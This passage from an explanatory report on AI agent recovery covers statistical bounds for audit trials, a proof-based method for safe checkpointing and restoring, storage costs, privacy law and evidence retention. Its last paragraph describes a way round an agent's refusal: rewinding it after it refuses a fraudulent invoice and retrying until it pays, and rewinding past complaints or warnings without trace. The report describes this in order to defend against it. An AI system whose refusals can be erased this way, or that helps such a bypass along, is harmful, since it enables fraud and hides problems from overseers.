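|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An auditor who sees 300 correct payments and no wrong ones can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. If that rate applied to all forty of the manufacturer's daily invoices, it would still allow up to two wrong payments a week. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

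The trials also have to be independent, and repeats of the same case usually aren't. Wang, Wen and colleagues recommend treating each task as a cluster for this reason. A standard approximation for the effective number of trials is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of trials per case and $\rho$ measures how alike the results for one case are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). GPT-5.4 Mini's 500 sessions without a failure, in the study by Giovanny and colleagues, seem to put its failure rate below 0.6%. But with only ten cases, there were about 50 sessions for each. With $\rho = 0.1$ the effective number is 85 and the bound is 3.5%. With $\rho = 1$ it is ten and the bound is 26%. An auditor with a fixed budget usually learns more from new suppliers, wordings and kinds of error than from running one case again.

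Recovery is also harder to judge when the clean copy makes mistakes too. Suppose the recovered copy fails 12 times in 300 trials and the clean copy fails 6 times (invented figures). The gap is 2 percentage points, but its 95% range runs from roughly −0.7 to 4.7. The lack of a statistically significant difference shouldn't count as a pass, because running fewer trials would then make it easier to pass. The auditor should decide beforehand what gap is acceptable and require the whole range to fall below it. If the limit were 3 points, this result would be inconclusive.

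An operator who expects to use the procedure often may care more about whether it works every time. If $c$ of $n$ trial recoveries succeed, an estimate of the chance that $k$ further recoveries all succeed is

$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If 38 of 40 trials succeed (95%), the estimated chance that twelve recoveries in a row work is 48%. This estimate assumes that the auditor resets everything between trials, including the simulated bank.

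An auditor who can inspect the state directly needs fewer trials. If the auditor confirms that the recovered model receives exactly the same input as the clean one and that the server holds no stale cache, that is better evidence of recovery than 300 correct payments. Trials are still useful for finding state that nobody thought to compare.

### What a proof can establish

Tests cover only the cases somebody has tried. Zheng, who also led the work on ACRFence, Song and colleagues (2026) instead prove when it is safe to save a running agent's state, split the run into alternatives, restore a checkpoint or combine two branches. Their paper, *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?*, is the only one with machine-checked proofs among the eight 2026 systems and studies of agent recovery that Wang, Wen and colleagues compare.

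In the main example, a school wants an agent to buy one laptop. The agent saves a checkpoint, gets the school's approval and authorises a payment to supplier R. It then restores the checkpoint to consider supplier L. Software that reads only the restored state might request approval again, or pay L as well as R.

Zheng and colleagues count a restore as safe if it meets two conditions. First, every later action must obey the policy when everything the agent authorised before the restore is also counted. Second, every result that somebody still requires must remain achievable, whatever permitted step the agent takes next. Under the second condition, a rollback can be unsafe even if no later action breaks a rule, because it may drop part of the task unnoticed. Only the authority that required a result, here the school, can approve dropping it.

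The checking algorithm begins with the set $B_0$ of all complete ways to finish the task within the policy. Each member is a pair $(o, y)$, where $o$ is a result and $y$ a sequence of actions that achieves it. The algorithm then repeatedly discards any sequence that could leave another required result stranded:

$$B_{i+1} = \{(o,y) \in B_i : \text{for every beginning } z \text{ of } y \text{ and every result } o' \text{ still open after } z,\ \text{some } (o',y') \in B_i \text{ begins with } z\}$$

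It stops when it finds nothing more to remove. If the set is empty, no safe way to proceed exists, and the list of removals proves it. Otherwise, the set contains every safe way to proceed.

Two safe plans can be unsafe together, as in a software release. A normal release requires approval and then deployment, while an emergency release requires deployment and then a report. The policy allows both sequences but forbids approval after deployment. In this example, the workflow must also keep both types of release possible. Deploying first rules out a normal release, so the algorithm removes the emergency sequence. An emergency release is then impossible, so the algorithm also removes the normal sequence and rejects the plan.

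Zheng and colleagues also prove that an exact checker needs four kinds of information: the task and its required results, which requests refer to the same action, what the agent has already authorised and done, and which rules apply to a request that overlaps the change. If any of these is missing, two situations can look identical to the checker but need opposite answers. For example, an operator who logs every payment request without recording the invoice can't tell a duplicate from a genuine second payment.

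Lean, a program that checks proofs, verified the core of the method for finite workflows, including all six forms of splitting, restoring and merging. Written proofs cover the more general case and the result about missing information. The workflow checker took at most 54 milliseconds on accepted workflows with up to 128 results, though its running time can grow very quickly if the steps can happen in many orders.

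The guarantee depends on demanding assumptions. Every tool call must pass through trusted software that keeps a complete record the agent can't alter. The operator must register a finite list of all possible calls in advance. Each change must take effect completely or not at all, even if the machine crashes. Outside services must recognise repeated requests or report what happened to earlier ones. An agent with unrestricted access to a shell or web browser would violate the first assumption.

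The proof also does not cover the contents of the model's context. The checker could stop a restored invoice agent from paying the same invoice twice, but it would allow a payment to the wrong Harlow account unless the policy listed the right one. The proof therefore supports restoring an agent's permissions and obligations safely, but an operator would still need the four-copy test to see whether the error is gone.

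### Costs and conflicts

Frequent checkpoints can take up a lot of storage. If a full copy of the invoice agent's sandbox takes 4 gigabytes (an invented figure), saving one after each of 40 invoices a day for 30 working days takes 4.8 terabytes. One copy a day takes 120 gigabytes, but the manufacturer could then lose a day's work in a rollback. Saving only what has changed since the last copy reduces the storage needed.

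Resetting a personal assistant also removes preferences that the user built up over months and may never have written down. Users who expect this loss may put off a reset they need, so it helps to let them save the good memories first and restore them one at a time.

Saved copies can conflict with privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand that organisations erase their personal data, with some exceptions, such as data needed for legal claims. An operator might delete the name of a supplier's contact from the live system but leave it in dozens of checkpoints, and restoring any of them would bring it back. The operator can keep a list of deletions where a restore won't overwrite it, and repeat them after every restore. Alternatively, it can encrypt each person's data with a separate key and destroy the key on request, which makes the data unreadable in every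 copy encrypted with that key.

A reset can also destroy evidence. In Yue's case, the compaction summary could have confirmed or ruled out her explanation. An operator should therefore make a sealed copy of the faulty state before repairing it. Keeping such a copy may become a legal duty in some cases, because the European Union amendment lets the AI Office order companies to retain data the Office needs to assess compliance. That power mainly covers systems whose provider also made the underlying model, so a manufacturer that merely uses an agent would normally answer to national authorities.

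The sealed copy may contain personal data that someone has asked the operator to erase. Shah and Kathrotia suggest replacing identifiers in the audit log with codes that only a key holder can compute, and keeping any full text in an encrypted or access-controlled store. This limits who can read the data but doesn't settle how long the operator may keep it. Their design also assumes that the operator can't rewrite the store, which a regulator might not want to accept without proof. Depositing the latest hash with an outside auditor each day would make later changes to earlier records detectable.

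People can misuse the power to rewind an agent. An employee who wants a fraudulent invoice paid could submit it, see the agent refuse, restore the previous checkpoint and try again. If the agent catches the fraud 95% of the time and each attempt is independent, the employee has a 64% chance of succeeding within twenty attempts. The agent won't notice the repeated attempts, because each rollback erases its memory of them. An operator could also rewind past a customer's complaint or a warning from the agent and leave no trace in the conversation. The operator can reduce these risks by recording every rewind in a log that rollbacks don't change, and by requiring a second person to approve any rewind that removes a refusal or a complaint.
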